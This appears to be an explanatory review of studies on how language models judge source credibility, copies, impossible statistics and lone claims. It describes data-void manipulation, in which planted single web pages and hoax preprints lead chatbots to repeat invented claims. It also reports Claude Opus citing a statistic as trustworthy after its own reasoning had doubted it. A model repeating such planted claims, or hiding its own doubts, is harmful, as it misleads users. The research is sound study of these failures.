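Schuster and colleagues also finetuned Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer with and without a repeated table. They kept a frozen copy of the original model as a "teacher" and trained a "student" that started out identical. Each training example had two versions, one with both tables appearing once and another with one of them repeated. The student learned to match the teacher's answer to the version without repetition, whichever version it was given:

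loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term preserves the model's existing source preferences, and the second penalizes any change caused by the repeated table. Training used 1,500 examples with newspapers and individuals as sources and took less than an hour on one graphics card.

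The researchers tested the student model on new subjects with government and social media sources, and also instructed it to consider credibility. Between a government source and a table without a source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source, which fell from 29.6 points to 21.5. Between government and social media sources, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, and the small preference for the government source rose from 3.4 points to 9.1.

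The method has a drawback that these figures don't measure. A model trained to disregard a second identical table may also disregard real corroboration when two independent sources present the same data in the same form. The examples contained only exact copies, so they don't show whether the student would discount a reworded one. Removing duplicates before the model reads them would have worked equally well in this experiment, as the researchers acknowledge, but it is harder with ordinary web pages.

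### Unreliable sources without a rival

Preferring the better of two sources is a different skill from rejecting a bad source that nothing contradicts. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, measured both. They sorted sources into three classes:

- **Trustworthy:** encyclopedias and respected news organizations, whose factual claims go through editorial review.
- **Potentially trustworthy:** forums, blogs and social media, which mix facts with jokes and misinformation.
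- **Objectively untrustworthy:** fiction and documents with no attribution at all.

GPT-4o wrote documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters in the style of sources such as Encyclopedia Britannica, Reddit and a fan fiction site. Each document came with a web address, and the prompts included an instruction to disregard untrustworthy sources. In one task, the only relevant document was untrustworthy, so the correct answer was "I don't know". In another, a reliable and an unreliable document gave different figures. In the third, the model had to write a factual summary from two documents without using a fact that appeared only in the unreliable one.

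The table gives the error rates when the unreliable document was fan fiction and the reliable one, if any, was from Britannica.

| Task | Status of the unreliable claim | GPT-4o | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with only the fan fiction available | Uncorroborated | 99.8% | 99.8% | 71.3% |
| Choose between the two figures | Contradicted | 24.3% | 2.8% | 6.7% |
| Summarize both documents | Uncorroborated | 29.5% | 48.7% | 6.7% |

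OpenAI's o3 almost always recognized that Britannica was the better source, but it almost never declined to answer when fan fiction was its only source. A model can therefore use a source's low credibility to settle a conflict and still accept an uncorroborated claim from that source. If models accept claims from fan fiction this readily, they will probably also accept one from a respected dictionary without a warning. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

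Gemini's reasoning for one summary described fan fiction as creative writing and included a plan to use its details only if another source corroborated them. None did, but the summary still named a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in the fan fiction.

The scoring also penalizes some good answers. In the task with two conflicting figures, Ahdritz and Kleiman marked an answer wrong if it gave both, even though a reader might want to know about the disagreement. Gemini also lost points for abstaining. On pairs of real news articles with an invented conflicting detail added to each, it answered "I don't know" 22% of the time. When asked to explain, it often identified the Reuters article as more trustworthy.

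### Whether models notice copying

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that at least 18.9% of 200,000 English-language news articles were near-copies of an article from another outlet. They then showed four models one or more reports of claims about invented people, with no other evidence, and asked whether the claims were true.

The table shows how often the models accepted false claims. They accepted true claims at nearly the same rates because they had no way to distinguish true claims from false ones.

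| Reports in the context | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three identical copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three copies, with a table of their original source | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |
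| Three differently worded reports | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three differently worded reports, with a note that they are rewrites of one story | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

Llama and phi4 treated copies from different outlets as confirmation, and a note explaining that they were copies made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted a single report, so copies could hardly raise its acceptance rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded most to the note but overcorrected. It accepted a single report 64% of the time, and three copies should be as credible as the original. With the note, however, it rejected every claim, including the true ones.

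Copies of a report can also make a model less likely to express doubt. When "Unsure" was an option, phi4 chose it for 68% of the false claims after one report but only 4% after three copies.

Changing the invented outlets to Reuters, AP and BBC News did not significantly raise acceptance of these claims in any model. For identical copies, the change lowered acceptance from 90% to 55% in phi4 and from 76% to 50% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, perhaps because three rival organizations seldom publish exactly the same text.

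Rewording makes copies harder to recognize. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave four models documents that opposed their initial answers to controversial yes-or-no questions. Paraphrases of a single document changed 70–77% of the answers, while distinct documents changed 63–68%. When a model did change its answer, though, it needed about two paraphrases on average, compared with about 1.4 distinct documents. The models already leaned toward an answer, so the results don't carry over directly to unfamiliar subjects.

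Some newer models do discount copies when the prompt states who relied on whom. Zhang and colleagues compared two speakers who passed on the same record with two who each had a separate record. In a dispute between two possible answers, this difference shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 75 percentage points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42. It shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 59 points, whereas repeating a report shifted them by only 2. But in another arrangement of the evidence, independence shifted GPT-6 Sol's choices by less than 1 point, so whether a model uses this information may depend on the setting.

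A medical test found an even sharper inconsistency. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, gave GPT-5.5 a report of a clinical trial and two later papers, one about the same trial and the other about a separate one. For the claim that the drug erenumab reduces migraines, the model identified the separate trial in all ten attempts. Yet when asked to weigh the evidence, it counted the later paper about the original trial as independent corroboration in all five attempts. The same thing happened with the two other drug claims in the original test. With two further claims, telling the model to group papers by trial reduced this error from four attempts in five to none. Each of these claims had support from only one trial until a separate one was added. Because the test covered few claims, it is better evidence that the error can occur than of how often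 it does.

Telling a model to count each source only once can also make its answers worse, because reports from one source often contain some new information, as when two journalists attend the same press conference. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated the correct weight for three agreeing reports from one source, where each report is right 65% of the time. Together, the three deserve the weight of one report if they are exact copies, three if they are fully independent, and about 1.7 if the correlation between their accuracy is 0.3.

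The researchers gave models reports that could agree or conflict, told them how reliable and how dependent the reports were, and then added an instruction to count only the earliest report from each source. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their average squared error rose by 0.044, equivalent to an error of about 21 percentage points. Following the rule produces an error of that size, so their answers without the instruction must have been almost exactly right. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction made answers worse when reports were independent and better when they were exact copies. *Split the Labor* (2026) uses a more flexible formula, which adds up the evidence from independent sources and discounts repeated support within each group of dependent sources.

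If copies are removed before the model reads them, it doesn't have to judge which reports depend on each other. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into real news articles, grouped the articles that their software identified as copies, and showed the model one report from each group. This cut phi4's acceptance of false claims from 67% to 14% when phi4 itself had reworded the articles that carried them. Its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points. Software that compared only the wording missed every rewrite, so the researchers added a check for new names, dates and numbers. That check recognized only 17% of the articles that journalists had reworked from the same agency story or press release, because journalists usually add details of their own. It also can't detect separate outlets that agree to publish the same false claim.

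## Whether models notice and report that a claim is doubtful

To warn a reader about a doubtful claim, a model has to detect the problem, discount the claim, and flag it in the answer. It may detect the problem but rely on the claim anyway, or discount the claim without telling the reader why.

Most tests record only a model's final choice, which doesn't show why the model failed. For example, the models that Schuster and colleagues tested rarely chose "Can't be answered". They may have missed the problem, or they may tend not to abstain.

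### An analyst with impossible statistics

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested separately whether models detect a doubtful claim and whether they discount it. They gave six models an invented workplace discussion in which four sources disagreed about a number, and asked for a single estimate. The number was a company's customer retention, the return on an advertising campaign, or the prevalence of a disease. In the retention scenario, a senior partner gives a personal impression, a colleague passes on figures from a bank and a customer, and an analyst reports a statistical model's result. The main results come from discussions in which the analyst is the lone dissenter, so they concern claims that other sources contradict.

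The researchers varied how the analyst presented the same figure. In the barest version, the analyst says only that the model gives 75% retention. In another, the analyst describes 18 months of data on 2,400 accounts and gives a 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation in the data, of 72% to 78%. A third version keeps the description but narrows the interval to 74.97% to 75.03%, which is impossible with 2,400 accounts because an interval that narrow would require about 8 million. Other versions leave out the statistics or describe a technical method that doesn't suit the task.

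The Source Preference Index measures how far a model's estimate moves toward the dissenter:

index = (estimate − consensus) / (dissenter's value − consensus)

The consensus is the average of the other sources' figures. An index of 0 means the model followed the consensus, and an index of 1 means it adopted the dissenter's figure.

In one trial, the consensus was about 82% and the analyst reported 49%, with an interval of 48.97% to 49.03%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning called the interval suspicious, but still gave the analyst's work significant weight and arrived at an estimate of 52% to 55%. Using the midpoint, 53.5%, the index is:

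(53.5 − 82) / (49 − 82) = −28.5 / −33 ≈ 0.86

The model detected the flaw and still moved 86% of the way to the analyst's figure.

### The same flaw alone and in a discussion

A bare claim from the analyst had little influence. Adding a suitable method and valid statistics raised the index by 0.445 on average, which would move the estimate by about 15 percentage points in the example above. Most of this effect came from the method description, and the rest came from the statistics. Impossible statistics added about 74% as much as valid ones, although they should have added nothing.

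A method that didn't suit the task had almost no effect, so technical language alone wasn't enough to sway the models. Attraction to a precise number doesn't fully explain the effect either. When asked only which source they would rely on most, the models chose the analyst with impossible statistics 76% to 100% of the time, compared with 7% to 36% for the bare claim.

The researchers also showed the models the analyst's claim alone and asked for a statistical review. All six models criticized every claim, including the valid ones, so the researchers counted only reviews that identified the actual flaw. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.5. The last three columns show the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on the estimate, which would be 25% if all four had equal influence.

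| Scenario | Identified the flaw when alone | Questioned it in the discussion | Influence with method only | With valid statistics | With impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | 100% | 15.4% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Advertising | 15% | 1.3% | 66% | 77% | 80% |
| Disease prevalence | 96% | 1.7% | 74% | 75% | 84% |

The disease scenario shows the clearest gap between a model's ability to spot a doubtful claim and its use of that ability. The analyst in the scenario reported a correlation of 0.97, although measurement error limits such correlations to about 0.75. Opus nearly always identified this problem when shown the claim alone but almost never raised it in the discussion.

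The advertising scenario is weaker evidence that models fail to use an ability they have, because they rarely found the flaw even when they reviewed the claim alone. Few readers would notice it either. The analyst reported a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme by chance) of 0.00003 from an experiment in 14 regions. Fourteen regions can be divided into two groups of seven in only 3,432 ways, so the test can't produce a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003.

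In the retention scenario, the impossible interval gave the analyst no more influence over Opus than the method alone. The same was nearly true of Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4. These three models therefore gave the bad statistics about as little weight as they should have when the flaw was most obvious, which can't be seen from the overall figure of 74%. These shares are a rougher measure than the index, though, because they also include discussions where other sources agreed with the analyst.

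Models that questioned the statistics often endorsed the analyst anyway. In the retention scenario, Opus endorsed the analyst in 65% of the trials where it had raised a doubt, Sonnet in 48% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 77%. Opus questioned the interval and withheld its endorsement in only about 5% of all retention trials. These rates are approximate because another model classified the reasoning, and it agreed only moderately with a human about what counted as questioning. GPT-5.4's reasoning was not available.

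Endorsing the analyst after raising a doubt can be reasonable. The other sources offered an impression and some secondhand figures, and an impossible interval could be a typing error in an otherwise sound analysis. Opus's response in one disease trial is harder to defend. In its reasoning, Opus noted that the correlation of 0.97 could be a sign of overfitting (fitting a model too closely to its own data). It then cited the same correlation in its explanation as a reason to trust the analyst. Anyone who read only that explanation would have taken the doubtful statistic for a strength.

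### Warnings in the prompt

Pradhan and Goley tried three instructions to make the models more careful. Telling them to evaluate all sources critically had no meaningful effect. Telling them to check that each source's statistics were consistent lowered the influence of impossible statistics in some models, but also lowered the influence of valid ones. The most detailed instruction gave them a checklist of the kinds of flaws used in the experiment, such as an interval too narrow for the sample size. The table gives the index with and without the checklist.

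| Model | Impossible statistics, no checklist | Valid statistics, no checklist | Impossible statistics, checklist | Valid statistics, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
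| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

The warnings widened the gap between valid and impossible statistics in all six models, from 0.01 to 0.22 in Opus. These figures support a milder conclusion than the researchers' claim that the warnings produce blanket skepticism. But Opus and Sonnet also gave good evidence considerably less weight, while OLMo and Qwen relied more on the impossible statistics than before. Users could rarely write such a checklist of warnings, since they would need to know in advance what might be wrong.

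### Inside the models

The researchers also looked for signs of the flaw in the activations of Qwen and OLMo. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell apart two versions of the analyst's message in one scenario, then tested it in another. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

A probe that separated suitable methods from unsuitable ones scored 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. A probe that separated valid statistics from impossible ones scored only 0.52 and 0.56 in the discussions, though a similar measure reached 0.87 and 0.88 when the models processed the claim alone. The models therefore seem to have a general representation of whether a method fits the task, but when several sources compete, they seem to lack one for whether the numbers are possible.

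Models may still register a particular flaw. In the retention scenario, a probe on OLMo identified the impossible interval almost perfectly, perhaps because the interval's digits were unusual, but this didn't carry over to other kinds of flaw.

Later training did little to make OLMo discount impossible statistics. Across four successive versions from different stages of that training, the difference in influence between valid and impossible statistics grew only from 0.02 to 0.06, while the difference between suitable and unsuitable methods grew from 0.44 to 0.61. Pradhan and Goley suggest that published statistics are nearly always consistent, so training gives a model little reason to check them.

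### The appearance of rigor and the prestige of the source

The study varies how rigorous a claim looks much more than how prestigious its source is. The analyst is always an ordinary colleague. Varying the seniority of another person in the discussion, for example by having the partner mention an upcoming investment committee meeting, had practically no effect. But a passing reference to a meeting is a much weaker cue than the "verified source" notes that led most models to give up correct answers, so this result doesn't show that prestige is unimportant.

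The study shows that a source without prestige can gain influence through how it presents its claim. Reference works have their own signs of careful work, such as the pronunciation and part of speech given in the entry for "dord".

### Reports on documents that disagree

A model that writes a report can flag a conflict in its own words. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, developed a way to measure whether it does. Their method uses a language model to split a report into small claims and compare each one with every source document. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The method then calculates two scores, and lower is better for both:

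count score = claims in conflict / all claims

ratio score = average of [contradicting documents / (supporting + contradicting documents)]

Suppose a report states that a town has 40,000 people, and one almanac supports this while three contradict it. The claim is in conflict, and its ratio is 0.75. If the report instead says that one almanac gives 40,000 and three give 30,000, each almanac supports part of the claim. The method counts partial support as support, so this claim is not in conflict.

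When Gemini 3.5 Flash did the comparisons, the method correctly determined whether a claim was in conflict in 93% of 2,293 test cases. The researchers then asked GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B to write three-paragraph reports from documents that disagreed about 100 contested subjects, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. Between 50% and 56% of the claims in these reports were in conflict. Instructions to hedge and acknowledge disagreement lowered that share by less than two percentage points, and a more detailed set of rules raised Qwen's from 53.9% to 55.8%.

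These figures may understate how often the reports acknowledged disagreement. If the method splits a balanced sentence into "source A reports X" and "source B reports Y", it may count both halves as one-sided claims, so detailed instructions to attribute information could make a report more informative but worsen its score. The reports also came from smaller models, and stronger ones may do better.

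Having models check for conflicts as a separate step improved accuracy more than telling them to be careful. Models answered multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, using documents from a web search. Each model then checked its answer for conflicts and answered again using the results. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% when it was only told to consider the evidence. Where it had found a conflict, it corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of 171 right answers to wrong ones.

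A model can detect a conflict between sources and still accept the wrong one. One model first answered correctly that Singapore bans the import and sale of chewing gum but not chewing it. It changed its answer after the check because several documents contained the false claim that chewing it was illegal. The method gives every document equal weight. Having one model rate the documents' trustworthiness first raised its accuracy by only 0.16 percentage points.

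All of this evidence concerns claims that other documents contradict. If one reference makes a claim that the other documents don't mention, both scores are 0 because no document contradicts it. This is a perfect result, even if the report states the claim as settled fact.

### Doubt about claims that nothing contradicts

Models can express doubt about an uncorroborated claim when given the option. In Metales and colleagues' test with invented people, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of false claims from a single report when it had to choose between true and false. When it could also answer "Unsure", it accepted 11% and chose "Unsure" for the other 89%, so the forced choice had hidden most of its doubt.

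Gemini had overreacted to the note that all the copies came from one source by rejecting every claim. With the same "Unsure" option available, it chose that answer every time, which is more reasonable. But it expressed no doubt when three differently worded reports made the claim, even though nothing showed that the reports were independent.

Giving models an "Unsure" option doesn't make all of them more cautious. With the option, Phi4 accepted 33% of the false claims from a single report, compared with 21% without it. The option also suggests to a model that doubt may be appropriate, and ordinary users rarely offer such an option.

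*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence closer to ordinary use. The study examined 149 answers in which ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Perplexity's Sonar Pro used information from a web page with an invented claim that appeared on no other page. The researchers counted any nearby hedge or warning, such as "unverified" or "not yet confirmed".

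| Tone of the user's question | Answers that used the page | Answers with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50 | 8 (16%) |
| Excited | 55 | 14 (25%) |
| Skeptical | 44 | 18 (41%) |
| All | 149 | 40 (27%) |

Models gave warnings most often to users who already had doubts, but even these users usually got none. The count includes every kind of hedge, so the share of answers that mentioned that only one source reported the claim may be even lower. The study also did not measure how often models warned about well-supported claims, so some of these warnings may be general hedging.

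The invented pages were not respected references either. No published experiment appears to measure how often current models report that a claim in a trusted reference work has only one source. Models tend to favor prestigious sources, so they might give fewer warnings about claims from them, but none of these studies tested that.

A direct test could put the same invented fact in either an encyclopedia article or a page from an unknown website, alongside other documents that cover the subject but omit the fact. In some cases, a second, independent source would confirm it. The experimenter would count how often the model correctly reports that a claim has only one source, and how often it wrongly reports this when a second source exists. The question put to the model should be neutral and not mention reliability. The test should also vary whether the other documents would be expected to include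 the fact.

### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, says that Claude should use good judgment about documents and search results. Claude may trust an established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that the tool is faulty, but should show "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites". The blogger thezvi, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, lists "calibrated" (no more confident than the evidence justifies) and "transparent" among the document's standards of honesty.

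OpenAI (2025) describes how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. In one example, a user gets dizzy when standing up. OpenAI approves of naming the typical cause while saying there are many possible causes, and disapproves of stating a single diagnosis as fact. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Express uncertainty" among the document's guidelines.

These instructions are about poor sources or uncertainty in general, and none directly addresses a claim that only one good source makes. A model that was skeptical only of low-quality websites would repeat a respected dictionary's ghost word without a warning. In the earlier example, a careful reader gave a lone claim from a respected reference an 85% chance of being true. A model that stated that claim as certain would be overconfident, and therefore poorly calibrated, even if the claim turned out to be right.

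## When no other source mentions the subject

For some new, obscure or made-up subjects, a web search finds only one account. Researchers use the term "data void" for a topic on which searches return little or no reliable material. Anyone who publishes a page on such a topic can supply the only answer that a search tool finds. No other document contradicts the page, whether it announces a real discovery or a made-up one.

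Chatbots have repeatedly passed on inventions of this kind as fact. They do much better when somebody has published a correction.

### An invented eye disease

In early 2024, the medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team at the University of Gothenburg invented a condition called bixonimania, which supposedly caused sore eyes and discolored eyelids after too much exposure to blue light from screens. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* recounts what followed, drawing largely on a report in the journal Nature. The team put two posts on the blogging site Medium and two papers on a preprint server, where scientists share studies before peer review.

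The team also left obvious signs of the hoax. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, roughly means "lying loser". The papers credited funding to the Galactic Triad and thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up". The disease's name was wrong for an eye disease, since doctors use the ending "-mania" only in psychiatry.

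In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Some of these answers came from questions that named the disease. Others came from questions that asked about eyelid discoloration due to blue light without naming it, and these are better evidence that the chatbots had absorbed the claim.

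*‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers at an Indian medical institute made the same mistake, citing the preprints as genuine in Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal. The journal retracted their paper in March 2026, and Nature published its report the following month. The paper had only copied the claim, so all the evidence for bixonimania still came from one team in Gothenburg. But until the retraction, anyone who looked up the disease could find what seemed to be independent support in a reviewed journal.

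### What the case can establish

The case shows that widely used chatbots repeated an uncorroborated claim from a weak source. It is much less informative about why, because it was not a controlled experiment. The team did not invent a second disease described only in blog posts for comparison, so nobody can tell whether the preprints' scholarly format made a difference.

A preprint is also much less authoritative than a respected reference work. Osmanovic Thunström calls preprints "academia's sort of tabloids" and was surprised that the chatbots took them so seriously. The physician Mahmud Omar, who led the study in which models often accepted false advice in hospital discharge notes, told Nature that models make more such errors when a text reads as though a doctor wrote it. That could apply to the preprints, but nobody has tested it with this disease.

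The case also doesn't show whether the models learned the claim in training or found it through live web search. Developers usually need months to train and release a model, and the first answers came within weeks of the hoax, so those answers more likely came from search. This is especially true of Copilot, which was part of the Bing search engine. Later models may also have trained on the preprints or on articles about them. The preprint server has since removed both papers, so search tools can no longer find them there, but the removal doesn't change the weights of any model already trained on them.

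The route by which the paper reached the chatbots also affects how surprising it is that they missed its jokes. In the *Negation Neglect* experiments, models recognized that a story was false when documents containing warnings were in their context, but treated it as true after training on the same documents. A chatbot with the whole preprint in its context should have been able to notice that the paper was made up. But search tools often pass on only an extract, and an extract about symptoms might contain no sign of the hoax.

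Even without the jokes, a careful reader could have found reasons to doubt that the condition was real. They would expect textbooks on eye disease to cover a real condition with such an everyday cause, so this one's absence was strong evidence against it.

A lack of other sources is not evidence against a condition that doctors have just discovered, because no textbook would mention it yet. Every real disease has a first report, so a model that rejected all lone claims would also reject new discoveries. The model has to estimate whether other sources have had time and reason to mention the subject.

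### One invented term in a patient's case

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, measured how often models accept an invented medical detail as real. They wrote 300 simulated patient cases, each with one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease, and physicians checked the cases. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled By Fake Medical Info* gives two examples, a test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign". The researchers counted a failure whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail.

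The researchers then repeated the test with a warning, which Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes as a single line reminding the model that the information might be inaccurate. In a follow-up, *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on GPT-5.

| Model | Failures without the warning | Failures with it |
|---|---|---|
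| Average of the six models in the first study | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o, the best of the six | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5, in the follow-up | 65% | 7.67% |

The worst of the six models failed in up to 83% of cases without the warning, according to Medical Economics (2025). Setting the models to always give their most probable answer made no significant difference. The models failed slightly more often on short cases than on long ones with the same medical content.

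No other source mentions serum neurostatin, so these claims were uncorroborated. A patient case supplied only one invented detail, and the models made up much of the explanation themselves. The chatbots in the bixonimania case, by contrast, could repeat symptoms and a cause that the Gothenburg team had published. The term serum neurostatin also appeared as part of a task, without any source arguing that it was real. A model may accept such a detail because it treats the doctor who wrote the case as a reliable source on which tests exist.

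GPT-5's results suggest that it could often identify an invented term but didn't do so unless prompted. It failed more often than GPT-4o without the warning and far less often with it. Similarly, in the analyst experiment, models that easily spotted impossible statistics in a review rarely questioned them in a discussion.

The warning may also make models doubt tests that are real but rare. The first study could not detect this because all 300 of its cases contained an invented detail. Before adding the warning to every prompt, a hospital would need to know how often models still accept invented details and how often they doubt real tests.

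In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models without web access 100 questions about orthodontics in May and June 2026. Forty-five of the questions contained something invented, such as a nonexistent system of braces listed among real ones. The study included ordinary questions for comparison but did not test a warning. Again, nothing corroborated the false premises, and the models could check them only against what they had learned in training.

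| Type of question | Answers | Answers with a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Contains something invented | 225 | 50 (22%) |
| Contains nothing invented | 275 | 7 (2.5%) |

The models hedged almost nine times as often when a question contained something made up, but 78% of their answers to those questions still had no hedge. Claude Opus 4.5 hedged most often on those questions, in 42% of its answers, and Llama 3.3 least often, in 9%.

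These figures come from software that searched the answers for 36 kinds of cautious phrase, so an answer could count as hedged because the model was unsure about some other detail. Allaf and Ozcan designed the questions as a stress test, so the rates don't show how often models make such mistakes in normal use.

### A single page on the web

A model without web access may decline a question about something it has never come across, but one with web access can find a page and answer from that. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports on two audits of leading chatbots by NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online. The chatbots declined to answer 31% of the questions in August 2024 and none a year later, when they could search the web.

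In 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain tested how little it takes to fill a data void. He published an article on his own website, which gets little traffic, with a ranking of the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. It described an invented contest in South Dakota and put him first. Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours, he explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

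Almost nobody had searched for the subject before. Gizmodo's *You Can Hack ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that this makes it easy for a single page to dominate the results. Germain had also invented several traffic police officers famous for hula hooping. When his interviewer looked them up on Google during the conversation, its AI summary described two, including Officer Maria "The Spinner" Rodriguez of Miami.

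Germain's page succeeded without the authority of a reference work. When a model finds only one answer, the source's credibility may matter little. This fits the results of the SMeL Test, in which models usually preferred an encyclopedia to fan fiction but relied on the fan fiction when they had nothing else.

Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, later tried to displace Germain by publishing a page that put her first in another invented contest, but the AI tool she tried still named him as champion. Germain suspects that his claim had an advantage because his BBC article and several blog posts had repeated it, even though the BBC article said it was false. If so, exposing the hoax made it more prominent. This was only one attempt, though, and by then Germain's claim was not strictly a lone one, because the BBC article had discussed and contradicted it.

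Companies use the same method for profit. Germain cites research that found that in about 44% of cases when people asked ChatGPT for the best product of some kind, it cited a blog post in which a company ranked itself first. He also found medical product reviews that drew on a fake study posted by a company. Plenty of other pages cover these subjects, so an answer can rest on one self-interested source even when the topic isn't obscure.

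Warnings are uncommon in such answers, as Guerra and colleagues found when they planted invented claims on single web pages.

### When a correction exists

Two tests from the summer of 2026 examined false claims that had already attracted attention. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots two questions about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. One question was neutral, and the other assumed the story was true.

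An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the beginning, analyzed it accurately in the body, and reached the correct conclusion. It was a complete failure if it did none of these, and "muddled" if it did only some. On average, the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time.

For example, Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, and pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots rejected the premise. Other sources contradicted this claim, and the chatbots could have found an accurate account of the attack. NewsGuard had also written a fact check of each of the 15 stories.

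NPR asked search engines the same questions and counted a search as a failure if every relevant link on the first page repeated the false story. Complete failures were less common with the chatbots than with the search engines. The AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the links, though Google's summaries did much better than Bing's. A chatbot with web access can be a better guide to a disputed story than a page of links.

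The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) got less encouraging results. It asked ChatGPT, Grok and several versions of Gemini about false claims it was investigating, before and after it published its articles on them. It lists more than 30 errors from before publication and seven from afterwards.

| False item | Wrong before Full Fact's article | Wrong after it |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II mission | ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
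| A video of a 2025 march, presented as one from 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| A fake picture of people forming a chain around an Iranian power plant | ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok |

We would expect this drop if corrections help, but other outlets may also have published corrections in the meantime. The remaining errors show that chatbots can still answer wrongly after a correction is published. Most of the items were pictures and videos. To use a correction, a chatbot first has to recognize the picture or video as the one the article is about, which is harder than looking up a written claim. This may explain much of the difference from NPR's results.

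Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, who studies digital political persuasion, told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are sparse. Wack and other researchers found that a model's answers can improve greatly once fact-checking articles enter its training data.

A single correction can be enough for a chatbot to debunk a false claim. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy at the University of Washington, recalls conspiracy theories that only one source, written in Turkish, had debunked. A chatbot found the article and summarized it in his own language. But the correction also rests on one source, so the model still has to weigh it against the theory, and it could reject a true theory if the correction were wrong.

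Google objected that the questions in NPR's test were rare and did not represent normal use. The objection is fair for the overall failure rate but matters less for data voids, because subjects that only one source covers are usually ones few people ask about.

### What a model can do without a correction

When no one has published a correction, a model can still find out where a claim came from. NPR's researchers asked how many people had signed an online petition calling for the resignation of Taiwan's president. ChatGPT didn't have the true figure, but it replied that the reported figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited petition data, which gave the reader a good reason to distrust them.

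Other chatbots handled the same petition badly. When NewsGuard asked about it in Mandarin, DeepSeek cited an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik to support the claim that more than a third of Taiwan's population had signed. Copilot cited a site from a fake news network reportedly controlled by the Chinese government. The information ChatGPT used to question the figure therefore does not always lead other chatbots to question it, although the difference in language may also have affected the results.

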